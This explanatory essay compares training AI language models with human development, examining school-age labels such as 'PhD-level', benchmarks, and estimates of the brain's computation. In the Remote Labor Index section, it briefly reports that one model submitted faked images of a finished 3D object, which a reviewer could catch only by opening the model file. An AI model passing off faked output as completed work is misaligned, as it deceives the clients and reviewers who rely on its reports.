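# How far training an AI model resembles human development

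## How a child learns and how a model is trained

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Its developers build a neural network, a large set of simple calculations that depend on billions of adjustable numbers. An automatic procedure then tunes those numbers using an enormous body of text, so the developers do not program the model's abilities directly. They call this procedure training and say that the network learns, using words that were first applied to people and animals.

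The comparison with people is older than the technology. Alan Turing and other pioneers expected researchers to train machines as adults raise children, with a curriculum and clear developmental stages. The essayist Gwern (2024) asks in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* why nobody does. The current popular version describes a model as a preschooler, then a high-school student, then a PhD. How accurate either version is depends on how children learn and how models are trained. The two processes run roughly as follows.

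| | A person | A language model |
|---|---|---|
| Before any experience | Genes, the product of evolution, build a brain | Engineers choose a network design; its numbers start out random |
| Broad early learning | Early childhood, among people and things | Pretraining: predicting text |
| Directed learning | School | Post-training: examples, ratings and automatically checked tasks |
| Work | Learning continues on the job | Use, with the numbers fixed |

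The rows pair stages by their order in time and by nothing else.

### From genes to a job

Evolution changes a population's genes across generations, because individuals whose genes build a better-suited brain leave more descendants. This happens without any individual learning anything. Some of the resulting abilities are present at birth. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gave the example of a zebra, which runs after its mother within minutes of being born, too soon to have learned how.

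Human newborns can do much less, and they seem to inherit mainly a readiness to learn. For language, *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes what they inherit as a set of expectations about what any language can be, broad enough to fit every language but narrow enough for a child to learn one. The child then learns a particular language from the people nearby, along with faces, objects and household habits, mostly without lessons. Children also partly choose what they learn by exploring and asking questions. Gwern doubts that this explains much, since a child free to choose will watch the same video hundreds of times.

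At school, adults take over the choice of material, put it in order, set exercises and correct the answers. At work, the exercises become real tasks, and the corrections come from colleagues, customers and things going wrong. The same brain keeps changing throughout. A junior lawyer who mishandles a filing on Monday has usually learned something from it by Tuesday, without a scheduled training session.

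### From random numbers to a product

Nearly all current language models use some version of a network design called the transformer. According to *Scaling*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, the transformer contains no specific knowledge about language and only provides a general mechanism for finding patterns. The network's adjustable numbers are called weights, or parameters. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, pointed out to Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026) that the weights begin as random values, whereas a human brain begins with regions already connected to particular inputs and outputs.

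Some researchers have tried to give models a substitute for the inheritance they lack. Kotar and Tuckute (2025), in *Model Connectomes*, used an "outer loop", standing in for evolution, to produce a wiring pattern. They gave this pattern to a fresh model and trained it on 100 million tokens of text, an amount on the scale of a child's experience. In this preliminary work, the model did as well as or better than two closely matched models without the inherited wiring, both on language tasks and in how well it fit human behaviour and brain data. *Learning to Learn a Language* instead trained a model on artificial "languages" generated from random systems of equations, with a new one for every training sequence. Because no language appeared twice, the model could improve only by getting better at working out an unfamiliar language from the start of a sequence. Commercial models have no such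 stage and begin training on text from random weights.

That text reaches the network as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) gives a ratio of about four tokens to three English words. In pretraining, the first and usually largest phase of training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then compares this prediction with the actual next token.

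Suppose the text runs "The capital of France is" and the network gives "Paris" a probability of 0.10. The standard measure of error, the loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability, here about 2.30. For each weight, the procedure calculates the slope: how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. It then moves the weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

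new weight = old weight − (step size × slope)

With a weight of 0.500, a slope of 2 and a step size of 0.001, the new weight is 0.498. The procedure adjusts all the other weights simultaneously in the same way. The network might now give "Paris" a probability of 0.11, for a loss of about 2.21. This is one update, though in practice each update averages over a large batch of text. The update makes one continuation slightly more likely rather than storing the sentence as a separate record. Because the same weights are used in every other prediction, it also changes how the network processes other text. Pretraining repeats this step over trillions of tokens. What the network has learned by the end, including grammar, facts and the ability to follow an argument, is the accumulated effect of these updates.

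Each multiplication or addition during training is one floating-point operation (FLOP), a piece of arithmetic on decimal numbers. FLOP measure the total amount of work in a training run, not its speed. Our World in Data calculates that a single high-end graphics card running at full capacity for a year would perform about 1.1 million petaFLOP, or roughly 10²¹ operations. Researchers have found that the loss falls along a fairly smooth curve as developers increase the computation, the number of weights and the amount of text together. A formula fitted to such a curve is called a scaling law.

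After pretraining, a network can continue almost any document, but it is not yet a good assistant. Post-training makes it a better one by further updating the same weights. Developers show the model examples of good answers. They also collect ratings of its responses. Anthropic's 2026 system card for the models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 reports that the company engages crowd workers to choose between responses. A third method is reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems. The model makes many attempts, and the updates make whatever led to correct answers more likely. Recent gains in capability come increasingly from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news report on an international scientific assessment.

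Once the developer releases the model, its weights no longer change in ordinary use. The model works from whatever is in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, which includes the user's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents supplied. Amodei told Patel about windows of a million tokens, or around 750,000 words. He recalled giving an early model a list of houses with their floor areas and prices. The model continued the pattern, in effect fitting a line through data that was new to it. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this process, called in-context learning, as extracting patterns from examples without any update to the parameters. Text in the window is also more dependable than text from training. Karpathy told Patel that a model asked about a book gives roughly correct answers, and much better ones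 if the user pastes in the chapter, because the weights contain only a "hazy recollection" of it.

Fixed weights also explain why every running copy of a model, or instance, starts out the same. Training produces a file of numbers. Our World in Data estimates that the file for GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter OpenAI model from 2020, would take up about 700 gigabytes. An operator starts each instance by loading the same file onto a set of chips, and instances diverge only because different text enters their context windows. Two products can also share a file. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same underlying weights, but Anthropic adds safeguards to Fable 5 that block some uses in cybersecurity and biology. By contrast, two graduates of the same law school have had different childhoods, and neither can go back to graduation day to start another career.

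### Human counterparts of pretraining

At first sight, post-training looks something like instruction, and a context window something like short-term memory. Pretraining is harder to match to a human process. Writers have compared it to three, which differ greatly in speed and in what carries the information. The essay *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* illustrates the difference in speed by estimating that one brain, at a conservative two updates per second, makes about 1.2 billion updates in the 20 years evolution takes for a single generation.

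Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro (2026), in *The Darwinian Mind of the Machine*, regard training as hyper-accelerated evolution in an environment of pure text. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, also compares training to evolution, and places a model's birth at the start of each session of use. The online discussion *Why is neuron count of human brain relevant to AI timelines?* includes an argument for comparing training to a single human lifetime, during which the neocortex, the largest part of the brain, learns its own "weights" from experience. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, relate large models to the build-up of culture, seeing them as a new way for people to use information that others have accumulated.

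Amodei told Patel that pretraining is somewhere between human evolution and human learning, and that in-context learning is somewhere between long-term and short-term human learning, so neither has an exact human counterpart.

### When an argument from analogy works

These comparisons matter because people draw conclusions from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes the form of such an argument: a familiar case and a new case are alike in certain known respects, the familiar case has some further feature, and therefore the new case has that feature or a similar one. Here people are the familiar case and models are the new one.

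Counting similarities does not show whether an argument from analogy is sound. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", said of swans, follows the same logical rules as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but it does not follow that congruent line segments do, because the similarity, though real, has nothing to do with why swans flock.

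The philosopher of science Mary Hesse argued in 1966 that we can use the features a new case shares with a familiar one to infer a further feature only if the shared features are causally connected to it in the familiar case. The new case must also not be known to lack anything essential to that connection. For example, physicists once reasoned very successfully about heat as if it were a flowing fluid. But the theory of fluid flow depends on the fluid being conserved, so on Hesse's account the analogy was no longer acceptable once physicists learned that heat is not conserved.

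Hesse's causal condition is probably too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory and suggested that lightning, too, would be drawn to metal points. He knew of no causal link between those properties and attraction to metal points, only a strong correlation, but he was right. Paul Bartha's 2010 account allows for such cases. It requires a clear connection in the familiar case, whether a cause, a mathematical proof or a statistical pattern ("prior association"). It also requires some reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the new case, with no critical difference between the cases to prevent it ("potential for generalization").

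To apply this to people and models, we have to ask what causes the inferred trait in people and whether the model shares that cause. If the shared feature only accompanies the cause in people, the argument fails as a proof, though it may still give a reason to investigate. Franklin claimed no more than that for his list, which ends with a call for the experiment.

If "can" means "may", the fact that students who pass the bar exam can practise law does not show that a model that passed it can too. A licensing authority decides whether a student may practise, under rules written for human applicants, and in most American states those rules also require a law degree and a check of the applicant's character. The model shares only the exam result with those students.

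The argument that a model can do a lawyer's work because it passed a law exam usually uses "can" to mean "is able to". For people, the exam is a reasonable indicator of competence. The years of study that produce a pass also produce part of the competence, and the rest comes from untested abilities that nearly every candidate already has, such as remembering a client from one month to the next or noticing that a story does not add up. A model's score comes from pretraining and post-training, and the argument assumes that these also produce the untested abilities. They may well do so, but someone would have to give the model legal work to find out. The exam does show directly, without any analogy with students, that the model can answer written legal questions of the kind it contains.

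A child and a model can pass through the same stages of development for different reasons. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study of a model's checkpoints, its saved states at successive points in training. The model's internal representations moved from child-like linguistic features towards features that researchers can identify only in adult brains. The review suggests that the hierarchical structure of language may lead any learner along a similar path. That is possible, but *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) classes such matches as correlations, which do not by themselves establish a shared mechanism of change. Researchers could get stronger evidence by changing the order of the training data, the training regime or the network design, and checking whether the model's development shifts as a theory of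 child development predicts. The BabyLM challenge, in which researchers train models under limits on data and exposure modelled on childhood, offers one setting for such experiments.

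## School-age labels for AI models

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing proposed that programmers write a program that imitates a child's mind and then educate it into an adult one, instead of trying to imitate an adult mind directly. He hoped that a child's brain resembles a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", which would make the starting program easy to write. As a first approximation, he assumed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a human child.

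Turing hoped that a machine could start out like a mostly blank notebook, as he supposed a child's brain does. That idea has held up fairly well, since an untrained transformer is nearly blank. He also estimated that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a child, but pretraining takes trillions of tokens, far more than a child hears or reads. Turing had in mind a single machine that would grow up, whereas school-age labels are now applied to a series of separate products.

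### The ladder from preschool to PhD

The best-known school-age labels for AI models come from *Situational Awareness* (2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. He labeled three OpenAI models based on what impressed people about each one when it came out and what would impress them in a pupil.

| Model | Label | Typical abilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Preschooler | Wrote a few plausible sentences; could barely count to five |
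| GPT-3 (2020) | Elementary-school pupil | Kept a story coherent over several paragraphs; did very basic arithmetic |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Smart high-school student | Wrote and debugged fairly sophisticated code; outscored most high-school students on American college-entrance exams |

These labels are the starting point of a forecast, which runs as follows:

1. In about four years, models went from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student.
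2. Over the same period, "effective compute" grew by a factor of roughly 30,000 to 1,000,000.
3. Models improve predictably as effective compute grows.
4. Effective compute will probably grow by a similar factor by the end of 2027.
5. Models will therefore probably make another jump of the same size, to the level of a PhD or an expert.

Effective compute is the number of operations in a training run multiplied by the gain from better methods. A method that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the operations raises effective compute tenfold. Aschenbrenner used estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, that the number of operations grew by a factor of 3,000 to 10,000 from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He estimated that better methods added a further factor of 10 to 100. This second estimate is much less certain, because the leading companies had stopped publishing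 their efficiency gains and he had to infer them from prices and scattered papers. He expected effective compute to grow by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000 in the four years after GPT-4, with a best guess of 100,000.

Aschenbrenner called comparisons between AI and human intelligence "difficult and flawed" but used the school-age comparison because he found it informative. He also warned that the error bars on the forecast were large and that progress could stall if developers ran out of text to train on.

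Company executives have used similar labels but have not matched them to the same models. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said in June 2024 that GPT-3 was at about the level of a toddler and GPT-4 at that of a smart high-school student. She expected PhD-level ability on specific tasks to come next. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared GPT-3 to a high-school student, GPT-4 to a college student and GPT-5 to a PhD-level expert. GPT-3 has also been compared to an elementary-school pupil.

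This disagreement matters for the forecast because the labels determine the size of the jump. The step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 covers most of a childhood by Murati's labels and a few years by Altman's. Even agreed labels would only put the models in order, while step 5 also needs distances between them to define "another jump of the same size". Years of age don't give those distances, because a four-year-old and a seventeen-year-old differ far more in what they can do than a seventeen-year-old and a thirty-year-old, though both pairs are thirteen years apart. Differences in effective compute can be measured, but nothing establishes how many school years a tenfold increase equals.

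### What an age label means for a person

A teacher who knows that a new pupil is nine can guess a good deal about what the pupil can do. The pupil can probably read a simple book, remember yesterday's lesson and find her way home, but she probably can't do calculus. The teacher can guess this because children's abilities develop roughly together and in roughly the same order, so a few of them predict the rest. The teacher can also expect that next year, at ten, the pupil will still have most of what she learned at nine.

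Even in people, strength in one ability does not guarantee strength in another. Psychologists study this by giving many people a varied set of tests. Scores on nearly all the tests correlate positively, and a standard calculation finds the weighted combination of scores that explains the most variation between people. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives the usual share explained as 40 to 60 percent. The rest includes differences such as reading well but struggling with fractions. The share would presumably be higher in a group of children of mixed ages, because older children do better at almost everything.

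### Whether models' abilities rise together

Krakauer ran the same calculation on 19 AI models that had complete scores on five benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability), which cover general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. One combination of scores accounted for 90 percent of the variation. By this measure, performance on different tests is more closely linked in models than in people.

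Much of that uniformity may come from how the sample arose. Companies build each model to beat the previous ones, so later models do better at everything. Companies also train their models on overlapping text and aim at benchmarks they know. When Krakauer divided the models by release date and used four of the benchmarks, the share was 92 percent for models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 64 percent for models from September 2024 onwards, when developers began releasing models that reason at length before answering. The last group contains only four models, so the apparent split in abilities could easily be due to chance.

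A high correlation between models' scores on different tests would not be enough to justify an age label. Suppose three models score 20, 50 and 80 on school exams and 1, 2 and 3 on a memory test. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, but the best model still has almost no memory. An age label needs the levels to match, so a model with a seventeen-year-old's exam results should be roughly at a seventeen-year-old's level in other respects.

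Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to measure those levels in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as an AI that matches the range and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They based their list of what such an adult can do on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results. They divided the list into ten broad abilities, worth ten points each, and adapted human tests for each.

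| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

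GPT-4, which Aschenbrenner compares to a smart high-school student, had most of an educated adult's general knowledge but scored zero on reasoning about new problems. A high-school student with that profile would be hard to find. GPT-5 scored six points higher in mathematics and seven points higher in reasoning, but its scores on three of the ten abilities did not change.

The totals are open to dispute. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights, under which a system that scores 90 percent on speed and zero on memory storage still gets nine points towards general intelligence. He doubts that a system that retains nothing between sessions should be called generally intelligent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more basic problem that a test item may not measure the same property in a machine as in a person. For example,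 a person who repeats a string of digits has to hold them in mind, whereas a model still has them in its context window. Both objections apply at least as strongly to school labels, which reduce the ten scores to one word.

### Physics problems and freelance jobs

Current models are far stronger than GPT-5 but still uneven. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research problems from specialists across eleven areas of theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and experts in neighbouring specialties considerably longer. Many adapt a calculation from a recent paper. One involves taking black-hole equations that physicists had worked out for five dimensions and finding the corresponding result in four. This requires finding the paper, rederiving the equations and writing a program to solve them, which took one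 of the paper's authors about a day.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run code, got 49 of the 50 answers right, for an average of under $3 per problem. It still got 92 percent right without internet access. The open-weight model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash got 54 percent right with internet access and 50 percent without.

"PhD-level" understates part of this result, since Chandra and colleagues do not believe any physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of the problems. But the label may overstate how well the model can do other parts of a physicist's work. Supervisors often give exercises of this kind to graduate students who are just starting research. Physicists also have to construct theories, decide which questions are worth asking and turn those questions into calculations, and the 50 problems start after that work is done. At the time of the study,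 agents working alone had not produced a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. As with the law exam, a model's score is not evidence of these other skills in the way a person's score would be.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, October 2025) introduced a test that is closer to a job. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, the index consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. The median project took a human professional 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare the AI's files with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work.

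The best agent at the launch produced acceptable work on 2.5 percent of the freelance projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1 percent. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, from November 2026, Anthropic gives 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra therefore failed on roughly four in five projects, although it had solved nearly all the physics problems.

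The contrast shows that success on expert problems is a poor guide to how a model will do on paid work, even when the work is much less advanced. It does not show that models are more uneven than individual people, because the index compares the AI with a different specialist on each project. A physics professor would also fail most of a set of jobs that includes animation and architectural drawing. Some of the failures, though, are unlike those of a professional. 新智元 reports that in one 3D-modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of the finished object, which a reviewer could detect only by opening the 3D model file and inspecting the geometry.

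Different models also have different strengths. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports scores on an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. The differences are small, but which model ranks higher can depend on the subject.

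### Separate pupils

A child remains the same person from one grade to the next, but Aschenbrenner's ladder compares three separate models, each more expensive to train than the one before. GPT-3 did not begin as GPT-2, and GPT-4 did not begin as GPT-3. Developers usually train a new generation from random weights, often with a changed design and more text. The continuity between generations comes from the company's staff, code and data.

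When developers keep improving the same model after pretraining, the process is closer to growing up. Aschenbrenner cites tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on tasks in which a model has to act independently. The base version of GPT-4 completed 5 percent of them. The version that OpenAI released, after post-training, completed 20 percent, and by mid-2024 better post-training and tools had raised this to nearly 40 percent. These gains came without repeating pretraining, so anyone who gives GPT-4 an age has to say which version they mean.

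The lack of a persisting individual also removes the usual reason for expecting the next stage. A child reaches the next stage because the same body and brain keep maturing, but a released model stays as it is, and a better one appears only if a company pays for it and the methods work. In Bartha's account of analogy, this is a critical difference, because the connection that makes age a good predictor in children does not exist in a series of products. Aschenbrenner's forecast does not depend on this connection. Steps 2 to 4 concern spending, hardware and methods, and they would be just as strong without the comparison of GPT-2 to a preschooler.

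### The reply that models are "hobbled"

Critics attacked the labels almost immediately. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, called the high-school label for GPT-4 a leap of faith, arguing that competent high-school students could do many jobs that the models of the time could not, and that one could trust a student not to invent court cases for a legal brief. Kannegieter also argued that language models cannot reason. Several of these complaints were soon out of date. It is very hard to maintain that a system cannot reason when it solves unpublished research problems in physics, and Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, finds that the weak spots of Claude Fable 5.2 are no longer a matter of simple errors or made-up facts. But Kannegieter's more general objection, that plotting people and models on one axis hides how different their strengths are, does not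 depend on any particular failure.

Another objection is that the labels leave out learning. Much of what makes a preschooler impressive is how she learns. She works out how to use unfamiliar tools and get along with other children, and she partly chooses what to practise. GPT-2 could do none of this, nor could it notice a gap in its knowledge, collect text to fill it and train itself on the result. A defender of the labels can reply that they cover only present skills. That reply works for the preschooler label but is harder to apply to the PhD label, which stands for a researcher who spends much of the working day finding out what to learn next. If learning counts for the PhD but not for the preschooler, the two labels do not belong on the same scale.

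Aschenbrenner's answer to most such complaints was that GPT-4's "raw intelligence" was mostly there, but developers had "hobbled" it by the way they set it up. It had to answer with more or less the first thing it generated, it could barely use a computer, and it had no information about the user's company. He compared it to a clever new employee five minutes into the first day. He thought fixing these limits, which he called "unhobbling", would bring out abilities the model already had.

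METR's results partly support this, since most of the rise from 5 to nearly 40 percent came from changes made after pretraining. But the label now describes an improved model that does not yet exist, and a defender can blame any failure on hobbling. The reply is testable only if its defenders specify which fix should produce which ability. Aschenbrenner did name three fixes: more background material, longer reasoning and the use of a computer. Developers have since provided all three in some form, and models have become much more useful. However, developers also trained better base models in the same years, so it is hard to tell how much the old models would have improved with the fixes alone.

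Aschenbrenner listed the lack of long-term memory among the ways in which models were hobbled, and a year later Hendrycks and colleagues still gave GPT-5 a zero for storing new memories. A student with a broken wrist is hobbled in the ordinary sense, because the injury hides what she has already learned, but a student who could form no new memories would never have got through school. People need memory to develop their other abilities, so treating its absence as a removable handicap assumes that a model's abilities depend on one another differently from a person's.

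### The 2027 forecast in late 2026

Aschenbrenner expected models to outperform PhDs and the best experts in a field by the end of 2027, about a year from now. He also expected a "drop-in remote worker" by then, an agent that could join a company, read its documents, use its software and work alone on a project for weeks. He thought it "strikingly plausible" that models would by then be able to do the work of an AI researcher.

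The forecast has come true early for well-defined expert problems. Chandra and colleagues cite their own result in physics and important open problems in mathematics that AI agents have solved, including the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each.

AI cannot yet do the job of a remote worker, though it is getting closer. Epoch AI tests models on work that its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and holds them to the standards it applies to people. In February 2026 one of its researchers tried to hand over his tasks to AI, which failed all of them. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that in October Epoch gave six models 11 tasks to see whether they could automate its work, and the answer was "not yet". *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026)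 puts the average score of the two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, at 65 percent. Hong (2026) reports in a follow-up post that a later round included the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, but that none of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for an employee.

Mollick reaches a similar verdict in a different way. He defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. He considers Fable 5.2 "almost" there by that definition, but well behind people in some important areas. He adds that the definition excludes most jobs, because using a computer is only one of the tasks they involve.

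Aschenbrenner's forecast looks good as a prediction of the trend. Kannegieter contrasted it with a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that complex knowledge work, such as AI research, would be automated by 2060. Progress as of late 2026 seems to fit Aschenbrenner's date much better than theirs. Without a scale, it is impossible to say whether the jump since GPT-4 is the same size as the one before it.

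The trend's success gives little support to the labels, because a forecaster could have drawn the same line using benchmark scores and been just as right. The labels also suggest that a model with a PhD's results will have a PhD's other abilities. Aschenbrenner did not rely on this, since he treated the skills of a co-worker as something developers would have to add, but people who hear only "PhD-level" get no such warning. An employer who inferred from GPT-6 Astra's physics score that it could take over a job at Epoch would have found about a third of the required work missing or below standard.

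## Computation in a brain and in a training run

Aschenbrenner's forecast rests on effective compute, which people can estimate for machines. If they could also estimate how much computation a brain does as a child grows up, they could place that amount on the same scale as GPT-4. Researchers have made serious attempts, but the results are very uncertain, and models passed the central estimate years ago without becoming much like people.

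### Estimating the brain's computation

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) asked how many FLOP per second would be enough for a computer to do the brain's tasks as well as the brain, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He assumed that a computer doing enough arithmetic could match the results of brain cells, but not that the cells themselves do arithmetic.

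The approach to which he gives most weight starts from the brain's parts. Brain cells pass signals to one another across junctions called synapses. A person has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ of them, and each carries a signal between 0.1 and 2 times a second on average. Suppose that a computer needs between 1 and 100 operations to reproduce the effect of one signal. Then:

synapses × signals per second × operations per signal = FLOP per second

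The low values multiply to 10¹³ and the high values to 2 × 10¹⁷. Carlsmith finds estimates between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ plausible. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough, and he puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at under 10 percent.

Carlsmith also estimated the brain's computation in other ways. One was to measure the computation used by software that approximates some of what the visual cortex does, then scale it up to the whole brain. He treats the result as weak evidence that his range isn't much too low, because nobody is sure what that part of the brain is doing. Physics also gives an upper limit, since erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy and the brain's energy supply is limited. He thinks it unlikely that the true requirement exceeds this limit, though he does not consider the argument conclusive.

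All of these figures are for running a finished system, not producing one. In 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku performed about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, which is above Carlsmith's plausible range, but nobody had software that would make it think like a person.

### The lifetime sum

Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP by the age of 30. The table compares this figure with some training runs and with two much larger totals from a forecast discussed below.

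| | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | about 10²³ |
| A brain over 30 years, central estimate | 10²⁴ |
| The same, across Carlsmith's plausible range | 10²² to 10²⁶ |
| Google's PaLM (2022) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-4 (2023) | about 2 × 10²⁵ |
| xAI's Grok-3 (2025) | over 10²⁶ |
| Cotra's neural-network estimates for transformative AI | 10³¹ to 10³⁸ |
| Cotra's estimate for all of evolution | about 10⁴¹ |

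On the central estimate, training GPT-3 took about a tenth of a lifetime's computation, and training PaLM took two and a half lifetimes' worth. Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 comes to about twenty lifetimes. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Grok-3 was the first model estimated to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or a hundred lifetimes' worth. The report projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

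Outsiders know less about how much computation was used to train the newest models. Epoch assumed in its projection that the computation used in the largest training run would keep growing by a factor of 4.6 a year. If it has, the largest runs of late 2026 use somewhat more than 10²⁷ FLOP, which is more than a thousand human lifetimes of brain computation. This extrapolation could easily be several times too high or too low.

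### Forecasts from a lifetime and from evolution

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, built on Carlsmith's work to forecast when developers could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. She reasoned that the brain is a proof of concept, so whatever amount of computation "trained" it should be enough to train a general intelligence. But it is not obvious what counts as the brain's training, as Epoch AI explains in a summary of her method, so Cotra used six hypotheses.

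The lifetime hypothesis counts the computation that one brain performs from birth to age 32, while it matures. The evolution hypothesis counts the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons appeared, on the view that natural selection did most of the training. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ ancestral animals were alive at any time and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode, a tiny worm. This gives about 10⁴¹ FLOP, or 10¹⁷ times the lifetime figure. The estimate leaves out the world the animals lived in, which a developer rerunning evolution would also have to simulate. That might be harder than simulating the animals.

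Cotra put most weight on estimates between these extremes. She imagined a neural network that uses about as much computation per second as a brain, or somewhat more, and used a scaling law to estimate how much training it would need. Her estimates ranged from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP, mainly because she did not know how long a model would have to act before getting feedback on its performance. Feedback might come within a second, as in predicting text, or only after years, as in running a company.

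The simplest form of the lifetime hypothesis is that any decent learning program given a lifetime's worth of computation will reach an adult's abilities. GPT-4 is evidence against this, since it had about twenty times the central figure and Hendrycks and colleagues still gave it only 27 points out of 100 when measured against an educated adult. One possible reason is that a child starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped, while a model starts from random weights. Models may also learn less from each operation, or the central figure may be too low. At 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, a lifetime comes to 10²⁶ FLOP, which models reached only in 2025, and at 10²¹ it comes to 10³⁰, which no known model has approached.

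The lifetime hypothesis is hard to refute outright because that last explanation is always available. It is also little use as a forecast, since a model can exceed the central figure a thousandfold and still no one can say what should have happened. None of this contradicts Carlsmith, who estimated how much computation would be enough with the right software. He also noted that training a system takes far more computation than running it.

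Cotra's combined forecast, which centred on the 2050s, now looks about twenty years too late. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review, traces most of the error to the forecast of compute growth rather than to assumptions about the brain. Cotra's model and a later one based on it used a growth factor of about 3.6 a year for effective compute. The real factor was 10.7, because better methods made training three times as efficient each year, rather than the assumed 1.3 times. With the measured growth rates, the later model gives 2030.

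The review also finds that the estimates barely change if only a middle hypothesis is kept, a brain-sized network that gets feedback after hours or days. The biological totals vary so widely that a forecaster could have defended almost any date by choosing among them. Cotra was right that more computation would keep producing better models, but that claim comes from experiments on neural networks and doesn't depend on measurements of the brain.

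### Why the brain's total is so uncertain

The calculation above depends on a choice about what to count. It counts signals crossing synapses, but brain cells also undergo slower chemical changes, and some of their branches may process signals before passing them on. The estimate rises if a computer has to reproduce those processes to match a person, and falls if much of the signalling is redundant. Neuroscientists have not agreed on this, and Carlsmith cautions that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards low estimates.

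Comparing a brain with a computer in FLOP per second also depends on the task. Someone multiplying two eight-digit numbers on paper needs several minutes, and a computer does it in a single operation, so on this task a person performs far less than one FLOP per second. But a computer may need billions of operations to match the same person at recognising a friend in a crowd. Carlsmith therefore avoids claiming that any one figure is the brain's "equivalent" in FLOP.

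Treating synapses as equivalent to weights is another convention. Both are connections that change with learning, so people often compare their totals. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, roughly a five-thousandth to a five-hundredth of the number of synapses in a human brain. The brain's larger number of connections may contribute to how quickly people learn, but the ratio alone doesn't measure how much a model differs from a person.

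Cotra used the comparison to estimate how many weights a transformative model would have. She assumed that the network uses each weight between 0.1 and 10 times a second and performs between 1 and 100 operations each time. A network running at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second would then have between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ weights. Her central value, about 3 × 10¹⁴, is close to the number of synapses, but the range covers a factor of ten thousand. Engineers can also change the ratio of weights to computation. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a small fraction of the weights, so the model can have many more weights without more computation per token.

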